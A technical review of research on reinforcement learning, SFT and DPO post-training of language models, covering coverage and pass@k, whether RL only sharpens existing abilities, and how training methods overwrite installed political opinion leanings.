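If a model has probability $p$ of sampling a good answer, it needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of finding one, or 600 when $p$ is 0.5%. Training repeats the same prompts many times, and each success makes the next one more likely. A run that starts with a low $p$ can therefore show no progress for a while and then improve quickly.

Most of the experiments below use an RL algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

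A low probability also weakens the training signal when the model does find some good answers. Suppose there is one good answer, with a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0. The average reward is then $p$. RL follows the gradient of $p$, which is the direction of weight changes that raises it fastest, while SFT on the good answer follows the gradient of $\log p$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

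When the model samples the good answer with probability $p$ = 0.5%, RL's average push toward that answer is 200 times weaker than SFT's. GRPO offsets part of this by scaling up rewards in groups where success is rare, but this doesn't help when a group contains no successes.

### Coverage and pass@k

The same log-probability gap can give RL very different chances of sampling a good answer. Suppose the good answer's log-probability is 5 nats below its rival's. If the rival has a probability of 90%, the good answer has about 0.6% and will appear in a set of 64 samples about a third of the time. If the rival has a probability of 0.1%, the good answer has about 0.0007%, and the chance that it appears in 64 samples is about 1 in 2,300.

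The gap can also make RL look harder than it is. In the "You're welcome." pair from the previous section, the model wouldn't need to sample the exact paragraph of advice, because the scorer can reward any helpful advice.

What matters for RL is coverage, the total probability the starting model gives to good answers in all their wordings. Researchers usually estimate it with pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, its pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over the problems. To estimate this for one problem, a tester can draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

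$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one.

Two models with the same average accuracy can have different coverage. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per problem the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. RL can therefore reward correct answers from the second model on every problem.

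A more formal definition comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. They take a source of good answers $\pi$ and ask how often the model $\hat\pi$ makes one of its answers at least $N$ times less probable:

$$\text{Cov}_N = P\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) \ge \log N\right].$$

Lower values of this quantity are better. For $N$ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.9 nats. Unlike the gap used so far, this gap compares the same answer under two distributions. The quantity provably determines, up to constant factors, how far "Best-of-N", which samples about $N$ answers and keeps the best, falls short of the source. Researchers think some form of coverage is also necessary for RL, but they understand that relationship less well.

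Coverage can also get worse while a model's average fit to its training data improves, as happened with models trained on a graph-reasoning task. Average fit can be high even when a small number of good answers have become extremely improbable, and those are the answers RL would have to find.

Sampling also limits what the previous section's formula can predict. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the formula, the starting gap plus the reward difference divided by β, also describes ideal RL with a KL penalty. But training reaches that ideal only if it accounts for every possible answer, including those the model never samples.

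### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied coverage to test its effect. Their target was a film quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four models on a mixture of 20% target and 80% other film quotations to make it more likely to produce the target. They trained a second copy to avoid the target and left a third unchanged. They then trained all the copies using RL with a reward that was all-or-nothing except for a small deduction for extra text.

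| Model | Target made likelier, before and after RL | Unchanged, before and after RL | Target suppressed, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

Model size did not decide the outcome. The largest model failed when its starting probability was 0%, while the smallest succeeded after SFT had raised its to 8%. The unchanged Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps, then improved rapidly.

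The zeros mean that the quotation did not appear in 10,000 samples. Its true probability could still be as high as about 0.03%, so a longer run might have found it. A little SFT made RL work in all four models, so the starting probability limited this kind of RL but not what training in general could achieve.

Rewarding partial success can help RL reach rare answers. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes all five only 0.032% of the time, so 64 samples have about a 2% chance of including a full solution. But they will almost certainly include a correct first step. If rewarding that step makes it reliable, the chance of a full solution rises to 0.16%. Making the second step reliable raises it to 0.8%, and doing the same for the third and fourth raises it to 4% and then 20%.

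For the quotation, Clay and colleagues gave partial credit, with more for outputs that needed fewer single-character changes to match the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%, and the copies that started at 0% stayed there.

They also tried one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. It asks how many pairs of integers $(x, y)$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

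$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. A judge model gave partial credit for five steps, including factoring the left side and removing the duplicate pair. Later steps earned more credit, to keep the model being trained from stopping after the easy ones. Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

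| Reward | Target made likelier | Unchanged | Target suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After RL, correct answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After RL, credit for steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

When steps earned credit, the unchanged model found valid solutions that differed from the one used to train the first copy. The suppressed model never gave the correct answer, 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without that answer. So it had learned much of the solution, or at least how to reach 118, which also earned 0.6.

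Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behavior that the starting model almost never produces. Their results support this for starting probabilities of 0.5% and 3.9%, but the final success rate was still zero in every case that started at zero. The judge's list of steps also came from a known solution, so the reward gave the model information that an ordinary answer check doesn't provide.

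Coverage did not fully predict the result either. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, but only from 3.9% to 10.2% on the mathematics problem. The models and tasks were different, so the experiment can't identify the cause. It also used only one quotation and one problem, each for both training and testing. It therefore shows when RL can make a particular answer common, but not whether a model would learn a skill that carries over to other problems.

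Even uninformative rewards can change a model. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to models training on 100 mathematics prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests, while a model from the OLMo 3 family fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers argue that common answers receive more random rewards because they appear more often, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. That would help a model whose usual answers are right. It explains OLMo's fall less convincingly, unless the model was much less accurate on the training prompts than on GSM8K.

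### Knowing the steps without producing a solution

A model can perform every step of a task and still give RL nothing to reward. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

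Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single operations and combined sequences, then trained them all with the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows their average single-attempt success rate on 150 problems outside their training data.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
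| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After training on F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a combined problem when tested before RL. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from RL. After training on just 100 added combined examples, they produced some correct answers that RL could reinforce.

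Gemma improved despite scoring zero on the same test. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 samples in the test before RL would fail about 64% of the time. Testers should therefore sample from the prompts that RL will use, with the same sampling settings, and report how many samples they took to get a score of zero.

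Testing the steps separately can also mislead. The models trained on F and then on 300 combined examples scored at most 1% when asked to perform G alone. Yet they sometimes used G correctly within a sequence, and RL raised their success rates to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps as well as full solutions predicts more than testing full solutions alone.

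### Does RL only sharpen the starting model?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models anything new or only "sharpens" them by making answers they could already produce more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best-known argument for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem in some tests. The trained models solved more problems with a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

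With many attempts, a model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model solved 25 of these and gave at least one sound solution to 24. The RL-trained model also solved 25, with sound solutions to 23. Lucky guesses were therefore not the main reason the base model did well. Guessing is much less of a concern in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

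Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Their main starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already undergone SFT on another model's reasoning. Nvidia then gave it a long RL run to produce ProRL-1.5B-v2, which solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

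Some of these changes would occur by chance even if the same model took the test twice, because a rare success may appear in one set of samples and not the other. But chance should produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it can't easily explain 48 against 175. OLMo-2-1B had 83 gains and 104 losses, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

RL can reduce coverage because probability moved toward one kind of answer has to come from others. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, an earlier version of ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 30%, while the starting model solved 40%. Training doesn't always reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or an RL algorithm called DAPO. SFT maintained or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks,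 while DAPO reduced it on four.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) ran a controlled experiment showing how RL can greatly improve a model by selecting among methods it already has. They used arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols for the numbers. In some, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forward. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest by working backward. They used SFT to train the models to solve both kinds by working forward, by working backward, or by choosing between the two at random.

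All three versions scored about 80% after SFT. The experimenters then trained them with RL on longer problems. Models that could use only the forward method leveled off at about 60%, and those that could use only the backward method at about 50%. Models that could use both learned to choose the right one for each problem and scored at least 95%. The experimenters saw no new methods emerge during RL. The important difference was the range of methods each model could use, which accuracy after SFT did not reveal.

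In other experiments, RL taught models to combine skills in new ways. By Qu's account, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught models individual functions but withheld examples that combined them. The models learned to combine the functions through RL and could use that skill in new settings. Qu also describes *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), in which applying RL directly to partly pretrained models improved results with both one attempt and many. When SFT came first, RL mostly sharpened the models' existing output distribution. Loss of coverage may therefore depend on the order of training stages as well as on RL itself.

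Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. No answer has zero probability, so nothing counts as new if the model gets unlimited attempts. Li and Liu suggest asking which behaviors a model can produce within a practical number of attempts. By that standard, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 90% creates an ability, while raising it from 4% to 90% makes an existing one reliable. Within the numbers of attempts they tested, Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues give strong evidence that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, but they don't show that it can't create new ones.

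Even pure sharpening can make a large practical difference to a user who asks only once. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, although the model solved every question within 2,048 attempts both before and after training.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that coverage can limit RL severely under certain conditions. Their theorem assumes that:

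- The model's internal features are fixed, and training changes only the weights that turn them into token probabilities.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of $N$ tokens with $k$ options for each.
- Some setting of the weights favors each correct token over the alternatives by at least a fixed margin, $\gamma$, provided the earlier tokens are correct.
- The scorer makes no mistakes.

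When the starting model gives the correct answer probability $\alpha$, a basic form of RL can reduce the error on such prompts to $\varepsilon$ in roughly $1/(\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. All else equal, an answer that starts ten times less probable takes up to ten times as many steps.

The barrier arises when the starting model does no better than random guessing on some prompts. If the scorer rewards only complete answers, the number of answers it has to check can grow in proportion to $k^N$. If it also checks each partial answer, the number grows in proportion to $Nk$. For a 20-token answer with 10 options per token, $k^N$ is $10^{20}$ and $Nk$ is 200. The theorem also shows that no RL algorithm or pretraining method can avoid the barrier in every case. In the hardest cases, any pretraining method that used enough examples to avoid it would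 already have made the model nearly as accurate as RL was supposed to make it.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a typical RL run needs an exponential number of samples. Real questions are easier in one respect, because a mathematics problem has many correct solutions and their probabilities add up. They may be harder in others, because scorers make mistakes and partial solutions can be hard to check.

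The two researchers illustrated the barrier using an artificial task with 32 groups of prompts. For four of the groups, the starting model gave the correct answer a probability below one in a trillion. RL that rewarded only complete answers left those four near zero, while rewarding partial answers improved them.

They also tested Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems before and after post-training, with 64 attempts at each problem. Both versions scored zero on some of the hardest problems, which the researchers take as a sign that post-training did not expand the range of problems the model can solve. But 64 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as nearly 5%, and Clay and colleagues' successful run started below that rate.

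### Following the correct move in chess

The sharpening dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can list every possible answer. A chess position has few legal moves, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, could rank them all by probability. They pretrained small models on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct. After SFT, a move's probability depends on the reasoning before it, so they averaged it over 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle.

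Pure sharpening makes a testable prediction about these rankings. If RL raises every move's probability to some power $c$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, the gap between any two moves becomes

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{RL}}(a)}{P_{\text{RL}}(b)} = c \,\log \frac{P_{\text{SFT}}(a)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(b)}.$$

When $c$ is above 1, every gap between moves widens but their order stays the same, so a move that was behind another before training would be further behind it afterward.

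Shen and colleagues compared move rankings before and after RL in a 50-million-parameter model and found that some moves swapped places. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move into the top three from a starting probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong favorite while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Sharpening, which multiplies all the log-probability gaps by a single number, explained about 56% of the variation in the RL model's log-probabilities.

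The study is good evidence that RL can reverse a starting ranking, but weaker evidence that it can find moves the model never samples. The study counts a move with a probability of 4% as rare, yet such a move would appear at least once in 64 samples about 93% of the time. The mixed results on hard puzzles also help explain why RL steadily improved success in one attempt but barely improved success in 16 attempts, except in the smallest model tested.

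A model's ranking of moves can change a lot before RL begins. On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, though the correct one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move rose to first place, while a different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

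Across the test puzzles, SFT similarly shrank the gaps between moves to an average of about 60% of their pretrained size, although individual puzzles varied widely. Part of this shrinkage may come from averaging over many samples of reasoning, which the pretrained model doesn't write. If a gap shrinks to 60%, a correct move that was 5 nats behind its rival ends up 3 nats behind, and the odds against it fall from 148:1 to 20:1. A tester who measured only the pretrained model would therefore underestimate how often RL would sample the correct move.

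## Opinions: which training methods overwrite a starting leaning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on balanced data can remove a starting leaning, while DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) usually can't. SFT fits the model's probabilities to the training text and has no reference model in its loss. DPO measures change from the starting model, and RL depends on what that model samples. Experiments on political and moral opinions mostly follow this pattern, although the training data sometimes matters more than the method.

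### Where each method stops pushing

For a token with probability $p$, the SFT loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient pushes the token's raw score up in proportion to $1 - p$. The push is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.1 for a token at 90%, so SFT pushes hardest on the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

An opinion dataset can contain both answers to the same question. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers, A and B, and gives A a probability of $p$. A share $\alpha$ of the training examples favor A. The log-odds gap in favor of A is $g$ now and was $g_{\text{ref}}$ at the start. The average push on the gap is then

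$$\text{SFT:}\quad \alpha - p$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\left[\alpha - \sigma\big(\beta(g - g_{\text{ref}})\big)\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad (2\alpha - 1)\,p\,(1-p)$$

The RL formula assumes that the scorer draws one example at random, rewards the answer it favors and applies no KL penalty.

SFT stops pushing when $p = \alpha$, wherever the model started. If half the examples favor each answer, it stops at 50%. With the same balanced data, the DPO and RL formulas give an average push of zero from the start, so any existing leaning stays. The next table shows the initial push toward B in a model that gives A a 99% probability. The methods use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

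| Examples that favor B | SFT | DPO, in multiples of β | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

DPO can still remove a leaning if enough of the data opposes it.

### A version of SFT that protects what the model already favors

*Beyond Log Likelihood* tested training losses that push least on very unlikely tokens, the reverse of standard SFT. The simplest replaces $-\log p$ with $-p$, which changes the push from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. A token at 1% then gets a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.99. The formula $p(1-p)$ is also the RL formula above when every example favors the same answer.

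Which loss works better depends on how good the starting model's predictions are. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 base models on about 140,000 general instructions, once with each loss, and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2. After correction for length, the version trained with $-p$ won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The researchers also trained the larger models with lower learning rates, which make each weight update smaller, so model size may not explain the whole trend.

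Differences between tasks were much larger. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% on five mathematics tests after standard SFT and 36.5% with $-p$. On puzzles about words drawn in text characters, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% after standard SFT and none with $-p$. Before training, its average probability for the correct tokens in those puzzles was only 0.07.

Standard SFT can also overwrite correct answers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 82% on OpenBookQA before fine-tuning. Training on correct labels raised this to 95.0% with standard SFT and 93.4% with $-p$. When the researchers corrupted some of the labels, the model scored 27.0% with standard SFT and 91.6% with $-p$. Guessing would give 25%, so standard SFT removed nearly all of the model's ability on the task. The paper describes the corruption as small, and by the formula above, a small share of wrong labels shouldn't change the model's first choice. The size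 of the collapse may therefore depend on details of the setup. None of these tests involved opinions, but they suggest that SFT can replace a leaning whether or not the replacement is an improvement.

### Installing a leaning and training against it

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closest to directly testing which methods remove a leaning. It uses Pew Research Center survey questions, including 200 on which Democrats and Republicans differ in their most common answer. The experimenters wrote 25 rewordings of each of 100 questions, for a total of 2,500 training examples, and tested the models on the original wordings.

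They measured each model's leaning with an agreement score. If the model picks the Democrats' most common answer on $n_D$ questions and the Republicans' on $n_R$, the score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}.$$

If a model gives the Democratic answer to 60 questions, the Republican answer to 30 and some other answer to 10, it scores 60/90, or 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each party's answer equally often.

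The experimenters used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with training mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% Democratic answers in steps of ten percentage points. The versions' agreement scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The experimenters then trained each version further by five routes: SFT again, DPO, RL, DPO followed by RL, and RL followed by DPO. They tried all eleven mixtures in the last stage of each route.

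A second round of SFT removed every leaning. All eleven versions crossed 0.5 when the final mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. The same happened with Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B.

DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, as the formula predicts, and overcoming stronger leanings took a larger opposing majority. The version trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic answers, and reached the middle range, from 0.4 to 0.6, at 70%. The version trained only on Democratic answers still leaned Democratic after DPO with 60% Republican answers, and leaned Republican at 70%. With β = 0.1, the value used in these runs, ideal DPO would cancel a gap of 4 nats with a 60% majority and 8.5 nats with a 70% majority. The agreement score measures only which answer is more likely, so it doesn't show whether the starting gaps were that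 large.

RL was less effective at changing extreme leanings. In the version trained only on Republican answers, agreement stayed below 0.4 even when RL rewarded only Democratic answers. The version trained only on Democratic answers reached the middle range when at least 80% of the rewards went to Republican answers, but it never leaned Republican.

The next table counts the starting versions, out of eleven, that no final mixture could bring to balance.

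| Training after the first SFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| RL | 2 at most | 2 at most | 2 at most |
| DPO, then RL | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| RL, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Sampling probably explains the RL failures. Each training step drew eight answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers even more likely. If the opposing answer has a 1% probability, that temperature lowers it to about 0.14%, so the answer appears in only about 1% of the groups of eight. The other groups contain only one option, so RL learns almost nothing from them. DPO before RL may make this worse by concentrating probability on one option.

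In the routes that combined DPO and RL, every stage except the last used the original mixture, so the models had two rounds of training toward the old leaning and only one against it. Their extra resistance may come from the second round toward the old leaning rather than the combination of methods. The order of the two methods had no consistent effect. RL followed by DPO could balance every version of OLMo-2-7B but failed on seven versions of Qwen3-8B-Base.

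SFT had an advantage in these runs too, because its learning rate was 40 times that of DPO and RL. The difference can't easily explain why balanced data left leanings in place under DPO, since the average push is zero at any learning rate. It could explain part of RL's weak effect when the rewards were lopsided. Matching the learning rates, or training until the scores stopped changing, would separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the training method.

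### What a balanced score leaves out

Two models can both score 0.5 and still answer very differently. One might be undecided on every question, while the other firmly gives the Democratic answer to half the questions and the Republican answer to the rest. The experimenters therefore also measured confidence, defined for a question with $k$ options as

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log k},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

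When every stage used balanced data, average confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and RL. On a two-option question, a confidence of 0.25 means a split of about 79% to 21%, and 0.9 means about 99% to 1%. SFT alone therefore left the model closer to undecided, while the other two routes produced firm answers on both sides. The agreement score alone does not show this difference.

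Counting only the leading answer also exaggerates lopsided results. One model trained by SFT on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 0.72, which the paper calls amplification because the model's leaning is stronger than the imbalance in its data. But a model that learned the mixture perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, would score 1.0. When the experimenters used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank for every route, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear.

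### How easily the old leaning returns

Training can reverse a leaning without making the new one stable. The experimenters measured stability by the flip rate, which is the share of questions where a model first gave its favored party's answer but switched to the other party's after an intervention. They tested 297 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose first round of SFT was all Republican, balanced or all Democratic.

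One intervention removed half of the weight change made by the last stage of training. Another fine-tuned the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers to questions outside the test. The next table gives the flip rates for models that began with all-Republican training and then had one more stage. RL doesn't appear in the last two rows because it never made these models lean Democratic.

| Second stage and resulting leaning | Half of the last change removed | 40 opposing examples |
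|---|---|---|
| SFT, still Republican | 0% | 19% |
| DPO, still Republican | 0% | 24% |
| SFT, now Democratic | 38% | 21% |
| DPO, now Democratic | 94% | 63% |

A reversal made by DPO was much easier to undo than one made by SFT. The 40 examples are better evidence of this than removing half of the last change, which by construction moves a reversed model back toward its starting point. After DPO had turned a model from Republican to Democratic, the 40 examples restored the Republican answer on 63% of the questions tested, compared with 21% after SFT. When the reversal was from Democratic to Republican, they restored the Democratic answer on 48% after DPO and 24% after SFT.

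Prompts had a different effect. The experimenters told models that most people, or researchers, gave the other party's answer, or instructed them to ignore the question and output that answer's number. Instructions to ignore the question flipped 33% of answers in Llama models whose first SFT had been balanced, but only 7% in models that had kept a clear first leaning and 5% in models that later training had moved away from one. Even a leaning that no longer appears in a model's answers can affect how it responds to pressure from prompts, so a score taken after training doesn't fully describe the result.

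### Installed leanings and option numbers

The study's main limit is that the leanings came from SFT rather than pretraining. The base models nearly always picked the first option, so this format couldn't measure any leaning of their own. A leaning learned from a few thousand examples on 100 questions may be shallower than one learned in pretraining, or easier to reverse with the same kind of data. The experiment is good evidence about how training methods affect a recently learned leaning, but only indirect evidence about how they affect one learned in pretraining.

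A follow-up came somewhat closer to testing natural leanings by repeating the training on finished chat models, whose opinions came from their developers' pretraining and post-training. After SFT, their agreement scores differed from those of the base models trained on the same mixtures by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.07. The differences were larger on the routes with DPO or RL, particularly when the data was mostly Republican. The SFT result fits the idea that SFT also overwrites inherited leanings, although the chat models' leanings were fairly mild.

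The trained models had learned option numbers as well as opinions. When the experimenters reversed the order of the answers at test time, the effect of the training mixture usually reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers gave fewer of them. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect, though less for SFT than for the other training methods. In 67% of the training questions on religion, one group's usual answer had the higher number, so a model that habitually chose the higher number would appear to share that group's opinions.

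This weakens the study's evidence about values more than its evidence about training. The second SFT replaced what the model had learned, whether that was an opinion or a habit of choosing certain numbers, while balanced DPO did not. Testing the same claim with written answers would require a measure that doesn't depend on numbered options.

### A stubborn model or weak data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They sampled five written answers to each of 550 questions on eleven topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

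SFT quickly moved the models toward the stances in its data, so the same base model ended up with different stances depending on the dataset. The two datasets tested, WildChat and Alpaca, are widely used and were not built to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains AI-generated instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral share by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points and the neutral share by only 1.

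In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A developer who chose this dataset to teach conversation would also teach the model to avoid taking sides.

Training data can pass on a leaning even when it contains no opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, teacher models with opposite leanings answered questions on mathematics, general knowledge and pronouns, and smaller models were then trained on those answers. The smaller models' agreement scores differed in the same direction as their teachers', but by an average of only 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 63 points between the teachers.

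After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, SimPO and PPO (RL with a reward model and a KL penalty). The stances changed much less than during SFT. In detailed results for UltraFeedback on abortion, immigration and climate action, no stance moved by more than 13 points under DPO. Support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, however. The researchers call the changes minimal for all three methods, which is too strong for climate action.

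Small changes like these may mean that the model's stance is hard to change, or that the training data contains little signal for changing it. For example, if both answers in a pair support immigration and differ only in how well they are written, DPO can widen the gap between their log-probabilities without changing the model's stance on immigration.

To distinguish the explanations, the researchers measured the value gap in each pair, which is the Euclidean distance between the stance probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the two answers. If one answer is rated 80% likely to be supportive and 20% neutral, and the other 70% and 30%, the gap is 0.14. The largest possible gap is 1.41, when one answer is rated 100% supportive and the other 100% opposed. In most pairs from both standard datasets, the gap was very small, and the answers usually differed in length, tone or style.

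The researchers then built pairs with a wide value gap by having another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was always preferred in one version of the data, and the opposing answer in the other. The next table gives the average change in the preferred stance across the eleven topics, in percentage points, for two models first trained on WildChat.

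| Method | Llama-3-3B, support preferred | Llama-3-3B, opposition preferred | Qwen3-4B, support preferred | Qwen3-4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| SimPO | +17 | +1 | +15 | 0 |
| DPO | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |

DPO had barely moved these opinions before but now moved them a long way, so weak data was clearly a large part of the explanation. On abortion, Llama-3-3B's supportive share rose by 84 points when the preferred answers supported it, and its opposing share rose by 90 points when they opposed it. Nearly all of the change came from answers that had been neutral. A tester who had seen only the standard datasets could have wrongly concluded that the model's views could no longer change after SFT.

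The starting leaning still mattered for some combinations of model and method. Opposing answers were rare after the first SFT, and SimPO increased support in both models without increasing opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest changes to its fixed margin, since the training signal fades once the margin is reached, but this doesn't explain why the changes went in only one direction. They also conclude that DPO moves a model only partway when the data opposes its starting leaning. The averages support this for Qwen3-4B but not for Llama-3-3B, which moved slightly further toward opposition. These averages are a rough guide, because a stance that is already common has less room to grow.

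PPO's small effect could come from its KL penalty, as the researchers suggest, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's, so the table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. PPO also had a larger effect than DPO in another of the starting models, where it raised opposition to climate action by 42 points and opposition to progressive economic policies by 54, compared with 11 and 31 for DPO.

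The size of the value gap alone can't predict the effect of preference training, because it doesn't show which stance the preferred answers favor. In the balanced DPO data from the Democratic and Republican experiment, every pair contrasted the two parties' answers, but the preferences canceled out and the old leaning stayed. Before training, a developer can have a model classify the stance of every preferred and rejected answer. If the average gap between them is near zero, the pairs provide little training signal about the opinion. If the gap is large but each stance is preferred about equally often, DPO is unlikely to move the starting leaning in either direction.

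## Safety-related leanings set in pretraining

The opinion experiments mostly tested leanings that came from fine-tuning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead varied the pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI, measured how often each base model chose a harmful action, and then gave every model the same SFT and DPO. Large differences between the base models mostly remained after this fine-tuning, but the model with the worst score before it was not the worst afterward.

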